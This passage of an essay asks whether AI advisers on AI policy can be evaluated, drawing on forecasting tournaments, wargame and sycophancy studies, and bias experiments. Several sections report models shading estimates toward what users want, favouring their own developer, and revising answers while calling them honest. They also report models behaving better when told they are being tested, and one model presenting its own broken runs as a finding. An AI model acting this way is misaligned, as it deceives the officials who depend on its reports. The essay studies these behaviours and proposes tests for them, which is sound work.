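| Conditional forecasts | If a 75-day wait becomes law, will regulators catch a company evading it within a year? | A year after the law takes effect, or never if it doesn't pass |
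| Long-range effects | Does the wait make it less likely that people lose control of AI by 2035? | 2035 at the earliest, and perhaps never |
| Value choices | How much extra safety would justify getting new medicines four months later? | Never |

The answer to the factual question is 14 days. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, so the forecast about January can soon be scored too. Parekh also notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's plan, so an adviser who had predicted a fall would have been proved wrong within hours. But the ministry can't tell from the share price whether the wait is good policy.

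The long-range question may never get a clear answer. If nobody has lost control of AI by 2035, the wait may have prevented it, or there may never have been much danger. Anthropic's strategy depends on this kind of judgment, since Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

When the ministry has to decide, it will have scores only for the adviser's answers on facts and its short-range forecasts. It can test how much the recommendation depends on the adviser's other estimates by changing them one at a time. Suppose the adviser favours the wait because it expects the chance of a disaster to fall from 5% to 4%, but would oppose the wait if the chance fell only to 4.9%. The recommendation then depends on which figure is right, and the ministry can't tell that from the adviser's record on share prices and training dates.

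### Only one option happens

An argument for waiting compares what would happen if the government waited with what would happen if it didn't, and the government can observe only one of these outcomes. It could still collect the adviser's conditional forecasts about many decisions by many governments and score the ones whose conditions were met. This would show how well the adviser predicts what happens after a policy is adopted, but not whether it can identify what the policy causes.

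*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science*, illustrates the difference with the delivery company DoorDash. Customers with discount coupons may be much more likely to buy, so coupons predict sales well. But if most of those customers would have bought anyway, sending more coupons will mainly cost the company money.

Government decisions have the same problem, because governments don't choose policies at random. Suppose AI development is in a dangerous phase 30% of the time and a calm phase the rest. A waiting period halves the risk of a serious accident, from 40% to 20% in a dangerous phase and from 4% to 2% in a calm one. Governments can usually tell which phase they are in, and they impose the waiting period in 90% of dangerous phases but only 10% of calm ones.

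| | Accidents with a wait | Accidents without a wait |
|---|---|---|
| Governments choose as described | 16% | 6% |
| Governments choose by lottery | 7% | 15% |

An adviser who wants the best Brier score should forecast a 16% chance of an accident with the wait and 6% without it, because those are the rates at which accidents will follow each choice. A minister who read these forecasts as the policy's effects would conclude that the wait nearly triples the risk, when it actually halves it. The minister needs the numbers from the lottery, but the scoring rule penalises an adviser who gives them.

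A real lottery would solve this for some questions. For each new model, an agency could ask the adviser how a 90-day wait, rather than a 60-day one, would change the number of faults that testers find, then choose between the two at random and score the answer. With only a few new models a year, the results would come in slowly. The method also can't measure how the longer wait affects the risk of a disaster that would harm everyone, whichever company caused it.

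Despite these difficulties, officials need conditional forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether anything they do would change it. They recommend asking how the outlook differs under different policies. Forecasts that do this are more useful but much harder to score.

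### Ranking ventures before the results are in

Business researchers have run some of the tests that come closest to strategy. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) had a language model write business plans, and experienced investors on average rated them above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. A model's assessments of start-up pitches also correlated at 0.52 with those of venture capitalists. But nobody knew which plans or pitches would succeed, so the investors and the model may have made the same mistakes.

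*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a tournament that compared judgments with outcomes. The tournament used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025, all launched after the models' training data ended. Each model read anonymous 500-word summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers gave the same comparisons to 346 managers, who did three each. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without any technology. Everyone finished before the fundraising ended.

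| Who ranked the projects | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by their top five, as a share of the true top five's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

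(Elsewhere the paper puts the best investor at about 60% of pairs, but 67% fits a correlation of 0.45 better.)

The models' lead over the managers is convincing, but their lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Three investors are also too few to represent the profession. The managers' ranking hardly reflects a "crowd", because it used little more than one person's judgment for each comparison. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects using only models, the correlations were somewhat lower and the order of the models changed considerably, although the best ones mostly stayed near the top.

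The last column of the table depends heavily on a single project, which raised $481,926, more than a third of all the money. Nobody could have reached 85% without putting it in their top five. The managers spotted it although their overall ranking was poor. A ministry might prefer an adviser like that if missing one disaster would do more harm than misjudging ten minor problems. But one project is far too little evidence to show that anyone is skilled at spotting the most important cases.

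The tournament is closer to strategy than most forecasting contests in one respect: the models had to compare options using written descriptions, with no market price to copy. It is otherwise still a forecasting contest, because the results came within weeks, the judges could not affect them, and Csaszar and colleagues supplied both the options and the definition of success.

The tournament also gives some indirect evidence on whether skill carries over between tests. Csaszar and colleagues compared 19 models' results with their scores on three general tests. Scores on broad knowledge and programming hardly predicted success with the ventures, but scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, explained about a third of the variation. Claude models came near the bottom of the AI rankings although they did well on most common tests. Reasoning through hard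 problems seems to help, but a ministry that chose a model by its general scores could easily have chosen one that judged ventures poorly.

Even an adviser that forecasts very well may not improve the decisions of the people who consult it. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which people who could use a language model considered more aspects of a strategic problem but in less depth, and their predictions were no better. In the Kickstarter tournament, averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. If an AI adviser is much better at forecasting than the officials who use it, they may make its forecasts worse by adjusting them towards their own.

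### The dispute over whether AI can do strategy

Scholars of business strategy disagree about what such tests prove. Seven researchers set out their positions in a debate also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), in the same special issue. Csaszar answers yes, provided that researchers make strategy "verifiable". In chess, an AI system gets clear feedback on how well it has played, because it wins or loses. He thinks AI could learn strategy too if researchers gave it similarly clear feedback, for example by having it predict how share prices will react to a company's announcements.

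Teppo Felin argues that AI can't do strategy, because it learns from past patterns whereas a strategist has to form a theory about something new. He imagines a language model in 1633, trained on all the science written up to then. It would call Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun delusional. A strategy that everyone already finds plausible is also unlikely to give anyone an advantage.

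Most well-read people in 1633 would have failed Felin's test too, so it shows the danger of relying on received opinion more than a difference between people and machines. The best models ranked the Kickstarter projects well, even though the projects didn't exist when the models were trained. Felin's claim that language models can offer nothing useful about the future beyond a summary of how people talk about it is therefore too strong.

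Felin has better evidence in a study of venture capitalists by Bonelli (2025). Those who adopted machine learning and similar tools invested more often in companies that resembled past successes. They got better at predicting ordinary outcomes but were less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare, major successes. An AI adviser could likewise do well on many questions about AI and still miss an unprecedented development. It would not necessarily do worse than human officials. Karim Lakhani insists on comparing AI with humans, and points out that experienced dentists in one of his laboratory's studies missed 49% of cavities.

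Better forecasting alone wouldn't teach an adviser which question to ask. Mari Sako says that professionals have to work out what the problem is, whereas people taking an exam are given it. Forecasting tournaments also give participants the problem. The ministry has been asking how long companies should wait, but perhaps it should ask whether independent testers need access to the model before its developer uses it at all. An adviser could perfectly predict the effects of every wait from 14 to 90 days without raising that question.

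The introductory essay's "causal ladder" separates the skills involved into four levels. The first is predicting what will happen if things continue as they are, and the second is predicting what a familiar action would cause. The third is predicting the effects of an action that the organisation hasn't tried before, and the fourth is inventing a new way to solve the problem. Most tournament questions belong to the first level. A legal waiting period for AI belongs to at least the third, because officials would have to reason from analogies such as the waiting periods that competition law imposes on mergers.

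The essay expects organisations to hand tasks to AI where they can measure its performance, which may not be where its reasoning is deepest. That is sensible for tasks like adjusting prices, where feedback is frequent and mistakes are reversible. But for the waiting period, a ministry could delegate the short-range forecasts because they have scores, then treat the recommendation built on them as if it had been scored too.

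### Finding what matters in the evidence

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models could do its own staff's work, including planning research projects and drafting short articles about AI. These tasks are close to what an adviser on AI policy would do. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and staff checked the results against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these expectations on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

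GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This kind of error would be hard to notice in a policy briefing, because a reader who checked only the number would find it correct. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment.

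*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six newer models, none of which met Epoch's employee standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but a ministry choosing between them by Epoch's index of general ability would have seen almost no difference.

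No model met the standard, but that result is less bad than it sounds. Epoch had earlier removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the models will always fail most of the remaining ones. An adviser can also be useful without meeting every expectation, as long as someone catches its mistakes. But the models were weak at choosing the right findings, and a minister who reads only the summary of a briefing depends on the adviser to do that.

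### Simulated crises

Wargames test a model's strategic choices rather than its predictions. Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight imaginary countries over 14 days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Jensen and colleagues later tested seven models, some of them newer, on 400 written scenarios. The models differed widely, with Llama 3.1 8B escalating far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were most aggressive when playing the United States or the United Kingdom.

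Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe both studies in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* and tested how easily a user could change this behaviour. They ran a version of the 14-day game ten times under each condition with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. In some runs they lowered the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. In others they left it at 1 and added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. Actions scored from −2 for steps like disarmament to 60 for nuclear attack.

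| Condition | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Told to balance goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because such simple changes reduce escalation so much. The results can also support restrictions. If one added sentence can more than halve a model's aggression, another might double it, and an official may not know which sentences a contractor has put in the instructions.

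Part of the effect of temperature may come from the scoring. A random choice can lower the score by only 2 points but raise it by as much as 60, so a model that chooses more randomly will tend to look more aggressive, even if its preferences haven't changed. The experiments show that settings and wording can matter a great deal. But every model that Elbaum and Panter name from these studies is more than two years old, so the experiments don't show how a leading model of late 2026 would behave.

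We also can't tell whether the changes made the advice better because, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, their game does not measure whether countries achieved their goals. A country that disarmed every day while its neighbour invaded would get an excellent score. The game can test whether a model is consistent and follows instructions, but it gives the same score to a wise decision to stand firm and a reckless one.

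Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a simulation a clear goal, such as profit. Csaszar and colleagues cite a study by Allen and McDonald (2026) in which language models beat people in a business simulation of this kind. But the designers of such a simulation have to decide what causes what. If they assume that waiting periods make AI safer, an adviser will score well by recommending long ones, and the ministry will learn only what the designers believed.

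### Long-range forecasts about AI

The effects that matter most for the waiting period may be years away. Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They found almost none of the evidence a ministry would need to assess such forecasts. Few of the forecasts have resolved, so nobody can measure their calibration. Standard tests of AI stop being useful within about two years, and outsiders rarely check the most influential models of AI progress. This lack of outside checking matters here because the published estimates of how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence all rest on one group's modelling.

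The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the forecaster's knowledge does. In the largest recent survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap is reasonable, since employers take time to adopt new machines, but rewording questions about the same milestone also shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years. A minister who hears "2047" from an adviser should ask exactly which milestone the date refers to.

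The median for 2047 was also 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. A ministry can turn such revisions into a test that doesn't require waiting for the outcome. If an adviser's probabilities are coherent, its forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make later:

$$p_{\text{today}} = E[p_{\text{next year}}]$$

Suppose an adviser says there is a 30% chance of general intelligence by 2030. It also says there is a 90% chance that its estimate a year from now will be 40%, and a 10% chance that it will be 10%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10%, or 37%, so the adviser should already be saying 37%. A ministry could expose this kind of bad forecasting by checking, over many questions, whether the adviser's revisions keep going in the same direction. But an adviser that never revised its estimates would also pass this check, so passing doesn't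 show that an adviser forecasts well.

Sarma and colleagues suggest preparing for several possible futures and agreeing in advance on signs that would make officials reconsider. One of their examples is AI automating more than half of AI research. An adviser's forecast of when such a sign will appear could be scored within a few years. The ministry would still have to judge what the sign meant for how long to wait.

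The review is itself an example of AI advice about AI. Three language models did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. A reader can follow its arguments and look up its figures. A forecasting score for the three models would not have measured whether they chose the right gaps to write about.

### How good a proxy is forecasting?

The best argument for relying on forecasting scores is that advice depends on forecasts. An adviser who can't predict whether companies will obey a rule is unlikely to give good advice on whether to adopt it. Forecasting scores are also hard to inflate with fluent writing, whereas judges of business plans or policy briefings may reward whatever sounds impressive. Reasoning well about hard problems probably helps with both forecasting and advice.

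However, tournaments favour questions with clear answers and early deadlines, so they may select advisers who follow the news closely and know how often things usually happen. Finding a better option or noticing that a result came from a faulty experiment earns no points. A developer who trains a model to win tournaments may improve the rewarded skills and neglect the others, and scores would then become weaker evidence of good advice.

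How much a score should count depends on its correlation with the quality of advice. If both follow a bell curve across advisers, and their correlation is $r$, the chance that the better forecaster of two is also the better adviser is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Correlation | Chance that the better forecaster gives better advice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 80% |

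Even if forecasting skill and the quality of strategic advice had a fairly strong correlation of 0.5, picking the better forecaster of two would leave the ministry with the worse adviser a third of the time. Forecasting scores would be more useful for rejecting very poor forecasters than for choosing between two systems near the top of a leaderboard, because those systems usually differ little in forecasting and may differ much more in other ways.

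A research team could measure the correlation between forecasting skill and the quality of strategic advice by recruiting 100 advisers, including human experts, teams and AI systems from different companies. Each adviser would answer 200 forecasting questions and write advice on 30 real decisions that governments or companies were about to make. Two or three years later, judges who didn't know who had written what would rate the advice on whether it included the best options, identified the considerations that turned out to matter, and predicted the effects of the option chosen.

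Judges who know how things turned out tend to be too hard on sensible advice that was unlucky. The team could therefore give half of them only the information available at the time and compare the two sets of ratings. It would also need several judges for each piece of advice. If the ratings and the forecasting scores had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 means no random error, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only about 0.32:

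$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.32$$

The number of advisers matters too, and 50 versions of one model wouldn't count as 50 advisers. An observed correlation of 0.5 among 40 advisers would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.22 to 0.70. With 100 advisers, the range would narrow to about 0.34 to 0.63.

The team should also calculate the correlation separately for AI systems of about the same age. Newer models will probably both forecast better and write better advice, so a correlation across old and new models could be high even if forecasting scores didn't help a ministry choose between current ones.

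## Can an AI adviser's bias about AI be measured?

A ministry can sometimes discover that an adviser is biased without knowing the right answer. It can change a detail that shouldn't affect the advice, such as a company's name, and see whether the advice changes. Researchers have used this approach to test whether models tell users what they want to hear, favour AI in general, or favour their own developer.

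### Pressure from the user

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models from four companies a table of hospital prices and asked how a merger had affected prices. They had invented the data, so they knew that the merger had raised prices by about 4.2% on average by the end of the period, and that the whole increase was in three of the six departments. They used the same data with three versions of the request. The first asked only for the effect. In the second, the user wanted to show that hospitals raise prices after a merger, and in the third, that they don't.

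The most accurate models generally shifted their estimates in the direction the user wanted. When the user hoped to find no effect, the estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply. Allen and Peterson measured the fall as a share of the neutral estimate, so a drop from 2% under neutral wording to 0.5% under pressure would be a 75% fall. The models whose neutral estimates were closest to the truth often had the largest falls.

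The measure may explain part of this pattern, because a weak model that reports no effect whatever the user says gets a perfect score for stability. A user who writes "I want to show" is also arguably asking for help building a case, which a lawyer would give without misunderstanding the facts. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful analyst could present the results sympathetically without changing the numbers. I think that's right for a ministry's purposes, since officials who read a risk estimate will usually take it as an estimate rather than as an argument for one side.

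An official who asks for help showing that a waiting period is unnecessary may therefore get a lower risk estimate than a colleague who asks what the risk is. Asking in all three ways would show the difference.

Models sometimes resist plainly wrong requests. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models on three business tasks, each with a deliberate flaw. The first defined broad adoption of a global product as 100 users in a month. The second called for a company to move half its bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales. The third required the model to invent the cause of an incident for a client report.

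| Flaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd target | Challenged | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Impossible order | Challenged | Challenged | Challenged weakly | Accepted |
| Order to deceive | Challenged | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted |

One task per flaw is far too few to rank the models. But three of the four accepted the absurd target, which matters because foolish targets are probably more common in policy requests than orders to lie. Claude's clean record in this test doesn't guarantee that it will do well elsewhere, because a larger Claude model of the same generation was among those that gave way in the hospital study.

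### Favouring AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers and start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. Nobody knows how often AI should appear or rank first in such lists, so the researchers turned to questions with recorded answers.

They used American government records to find 495 pairs of jobs, one in AI and one not, that matched on occupation, state, industry and level. The models estimated the salary for each job. Then the researchers swapped the two job titles and left every other detail alone. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2% on average. In the records the AI jobs did pay more, but only by 2.7%, so the models exaggerated the difference by about 7.3%:

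$$\frac{1.102}{1.027} \approx 1.073$$

The records may understate the real difference in pay. They give the "prevailing wage", which is usually the going rate for an occupation in an area, not what the employer pays. If companies pay AI specialists well above that rate, some of the 7.3% reflects a real difference. Another experiment avoids this problem by using counts of degrees and other credentials. The models overestimated the number awarded by AI programmes by 28% more than the number awarded by similar computing programmes. All 11 models leaned towards AI in both experiments. They had no search tools and little or no time to reason, so an adviser that looked up the figures should do better.

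This bias could push advice on a waiting period in either direction. A model that overestimates the value of AI will overestimate the benefits lost by delaying it. But if the model also overestimates how quickly AI will improve, it may overestimate the need for delay.

Models may favour AI's output as well as AI as a subject. Trabelsi and colleagues cite research by Laurito and colleagues in which language models tended to prefer text written by language models. A ministry that asks one model to choose between an official's briefing and another model's should hide who wrote each one, though the style may still reveal it.

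### Favouring the developer

In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked each of six models 21,000 times how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. In most versions, the user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company, and the researchers varied the company. The user's choice of investment doesn't affect the chance of a burst, so the answers should have stayed the same.

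| Model | Change in the forecast when the user named the model's own developer |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | No bias found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 points |

A lower number is better news for the investor, so the Claude models favoured Anthropic, while Gemini leaned slightly against Google. A model might have read the question as partly about the named company's prospects, and some of Gemini's reasoning did discuss Google's advertising business. A second test made this explanation much less plausible. The user quoted a post criticising language models, with a company tagged at the end, and asked whether any company would reach artificial general intelligence with such models. Claude Opus 4.7 was 3.2 points more optimistic when the tag was Anthropic. Gemini was 3.9 points less optimistic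 when the tag was Google, mainly because of one of the three wordings.

Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models, because they developed most of their tests on Claude first. The GPT models may have shown no bias in these tests because they have weaker preferences about OpenAI, and they could still be biased about something else.

A model's moral preferences can also affect its estimates. In another test, the user asked for a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said the answer would decide whether a donation went to a good cause or a bad one. The researchers set the threshold at each model's usual answer, so an unbiased model would favor the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. An adviser that considers a waiting period good for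 the world might similarly exaggerate the risk of going without one.

Officials can't count on the adviser to warn them of its bias. In the giraffe test, Claude models often revised an estimate until it fell on the good side, while stating in their reasoning that the estimate was honest. In the investment test, they often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that it had affected the answer. A minister can't tell from such a disclosure how far to adjust the number.

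Some of this bias depends on the identity that a model's instructions give it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave GPT-4o a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had it write "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. With no stated identity, it made the choice that favoured GPT 53% of the time, which is about chance. With a one-line instruction that it was ChatGPT, the figure was 94%, and with one that it was Gemini, it was 0.2%. Word association is very different from policy advice and these models are now old, but the researchers also found the effect when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. A ministry should therefore test the product it will use, including the supplier's instructions. In the donation test, the instructions that Anthropic publishes for its chatbot cut the bias of two Claude models by more than half.

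### A swap test for the waiting period

Suppose officials want to know whether advisers treat rival AI companies evenly. They write two versions of a summary of safety tests on an invented model, one naming company A as the developer and the other naming company B. They then ask for the chance that the model will cause a serious accident within a year if its developer skips the wait. They put each version 400 times to each of three advisers, made by A, B and a third company, C.

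| Adviser | Average risk if A is named | Average risk if B is named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by A | 20% | 27% | −7 points |
| Made by B | 24% | 25% | −1 point |
| Made by C | 23% | 26% | −3 points |

If single answers typically vary by 8 points around their average, each difference has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. At first sight A's adviser is badly biased and B's is almost fair. But C's adviser, which has no obvious reason to prefer either company, also rates A as 3 points safer, perhaps because A has a better reputation. Subtracting that shared difference gives each adviser's bias towards its own developer:

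$$\text{A's adviser: } -7 - (-3) = -4 \qquad \text{B's adviser: } -1 - (-3) = +2$$

A's adviser favours A by 4 points, and B's adviser favours B by 2. B's adviser looked fair only because its bias nearly cancelled the effect of A's good reputation. If the ministry waived the wait for any model with a risk below 22%, only A's adviser would recommend a waiver, for A.

The 400 repetitions show only how the advisers respond to this summary. The size of the effect varied with the wording in the experiments by Betley and colleagues, so the officials would need to test dozens of summaries. They would also have to decide whether A's reputation should count. If A really has had fewer accidents, those 3 points may reflect good judgment.

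### Biases that a swap test can miss

Most AI companies would save money without a waiting period, so an adviser's bias could favor all of them. If the adviser took 10 points off the risk for every developer, the differences in the table would stay the same. Officials could look for such a bias by asking instead about a wait for a new gene therapy with the same test results. But AI and gene therapy differ in ways that should affect the answer. Trabelsi and colleagues could allow for real differences in pay because they had records, and no comparable records exist for the risks of skipping a wait.

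A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. When Betley and colleagues told models that a donation question was part of an evaluation, almost all of them became less biased. Without being told, few seemed to suspect a test. Even Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning showed signs of suspicion in only about 5% of the texts, although a model could notice a test without writing it down. Officials can make a test harder to recognise by taking real requests from their files and changing only the name. They can also ask some of the questions after telling the model that it is being tested. If this changes the answers, any test that the model recognises will probably understate its bias.

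A measured bias can still be hard to correct, because it can change from one version of a model to the next. If a ministry had measured Claude Opus 4.7's bias in the investment test and then added 6.5 points to the next version's forecasts, it would have overcorrected by about 3 points.

### Comparing AI questions with equally hard ones

An adviser's overall forecasting score probably won't reveal a bias of this size. An error of 6.5 points adds only 0.065², or about 0.004, to the expected Brier score. The direction of the errors is more informative. Officials could collect questions about AI that will resolve soon and word them so that "yes" is always bad news for AI companies, such as a fine or a failed safety test. They would match these with equally uncertain questions about another industry. Here is an invented result:

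| Questions | Average forecast | Share that happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 about AI companies | 32% | 40% | −8 points |
| 200 about drug companies | 38% | 40% | −2 points |

The adviser was 6 points more optimistic about AI companies than about drug companies. Unlike swapping company names, this comparison can detect a bias in favour of the whole industry. But because forecasts are typically off by 40 points, the margin of error is about 8 points, so chance could explain the result. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,400 questions of each kind. These would have to be about different events, because asking the model the same question again doesn't produce another outcome to check its forecasts against.

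Even 1,400 questions might not be enough, because one new law could decide dozens of them at once. AI companies might also have had unexpectedly bad luck that year. To check this, officials could give both sets of questions to human forecasters with no stake in AI. If the forecasters were also 6 points too optimistic about AI companies, the adviser's stake would be an unlikely explanation for its error. Their forecasts would also help show whether the two sets were equally hard. None of this would show how the adviser judges the risk of a catastrophe in 2035. Its bias might be larger there, and there is no outcome yet to check its judgment against.

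### Do advisers from rival companies make the same mistakes?

Consulting several companies' models should reduce a bias towards any one developer, since the Claude, GPT and Gemini models differed in the investment test, but it would do much less to reduce a bias towards AI. All 11 models in the salary experiment were biased in the same direction, and Trabelsi and colleagues caution against treating this as 11 independent confirmations. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, which includes a great deal of enthusiasm about AI, and some of that text now comes from other models. Officials can also cause a shared error by the way they phrase a question. Leading models from four companies deferred to the user's wishes in the hospital study, so an official who sends all four the same slanted question may get four similarly slanted answers.

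*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gives some indirect evidence from a different bias, the tendency of AI advice to favour individualism. Claude and GPT-5.4 had almost exactly the same degree of bias, and Gemini had somewhat less. The paper attributes the similarity to shared influences in training. But two advisers with the same average bias can still make mistakes on different questions.

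A direct test counts the mistakes that two advisers have in common. Suppose each gets 100 of the same 500 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 20 questions. If they are both wrong on 60, the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{0.12 - 0.20 \times 0.20}{0.20 \times 0.80} = 0.5$$

Some overlap is natural, because everyone tends to get surprising events wrong. Suppose a panel of people also gets 100 questions wrong and shares 45 of those mistakes with the first adviser. That correlation of about 0.31 suggests that hard questions account for much of the overlap between the two AI systems. The other 15 mistakes the two systems share could come from their training. This test again needs questions with known answers, so it can't show whether rival companies' advisers share an error about the long-term effects of a waiting period.

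### When the developer controls the evidence

An AI adviser can pass on its developer's bias even if it has none of its own. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less certain. The company's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

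According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the company's doubt. An AI adviser that relied on the statement would have repeated the lower figure with an accurate citation, and a swap test would not have detected a problem.

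METR could compare the two versions because Anthropic had shared the private report and other confidential data. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that it had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put progress at about twice the earlier rate. Under these terms, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a minister who uses the figure is relying on METR's judgment.

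METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic is one reason to trust that judgment. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. But outsiders can't tell whether they would have interpreted the redacted evidence the same way.

An adviser that works from news reports may miss further detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the result as development happening "around twice as quickly" as a year ago. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds METR's wide uncertainty range and its comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025. He also writes that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress, although most of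 them could not have seen the evidence behind it.

### Asking a model to review its developer's safety report

A company could have its own model review a safety report before publication. Unlike an outside reviewer, the model could read the confidential evidence without any risk of passing it to a competitor. But Betley and colleagues warn that even subtle biases towards AI from the same company could undermine the use of models in safety evaluations.

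They found some sign of such a bias when they asked AI agents to choose the best of four answers. One model had written all four, but the file labelled them at random as the work of different models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%, when an unbiased judge would have chosen each in 25%. OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT-4o label over Claude Opus 3 on one of two sets of questions. On a separate set of general questions, telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the effect of the labels. This would be hard to do with a safety report, because a model could probably recognise its developer from the contents.

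If the model points out a specific flaw, a person can check it, so the model's loyalties hardly matter. Its approval is harder to interpret. The company, or preferably an outside evaluator, could plant known flaws in a set of reports and attribute each report sometimes to the developer and sometimes to a rival. Suppose the model finds 75% of the flaws under the rival's name but only 55% under its developer's, and never raises a false alarm. If half of all reports have a serious flaw, the chance that a report still has one after the model approves it is

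$$\text{rival: } \frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5} = 20\% \qquad \text{developer: } \frac{0.5 \times 0.45}{0.5 \times 0.45 + 0.5} \approx 31\%$$

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Anthropic's February report offers a more realistic case, because METR has identified a weakness in the report's argument. An evaluator could test whether a model raises the same objection, as long as the model's training ended before METR published its review.

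## How much evidence is enough, and compared with whom?

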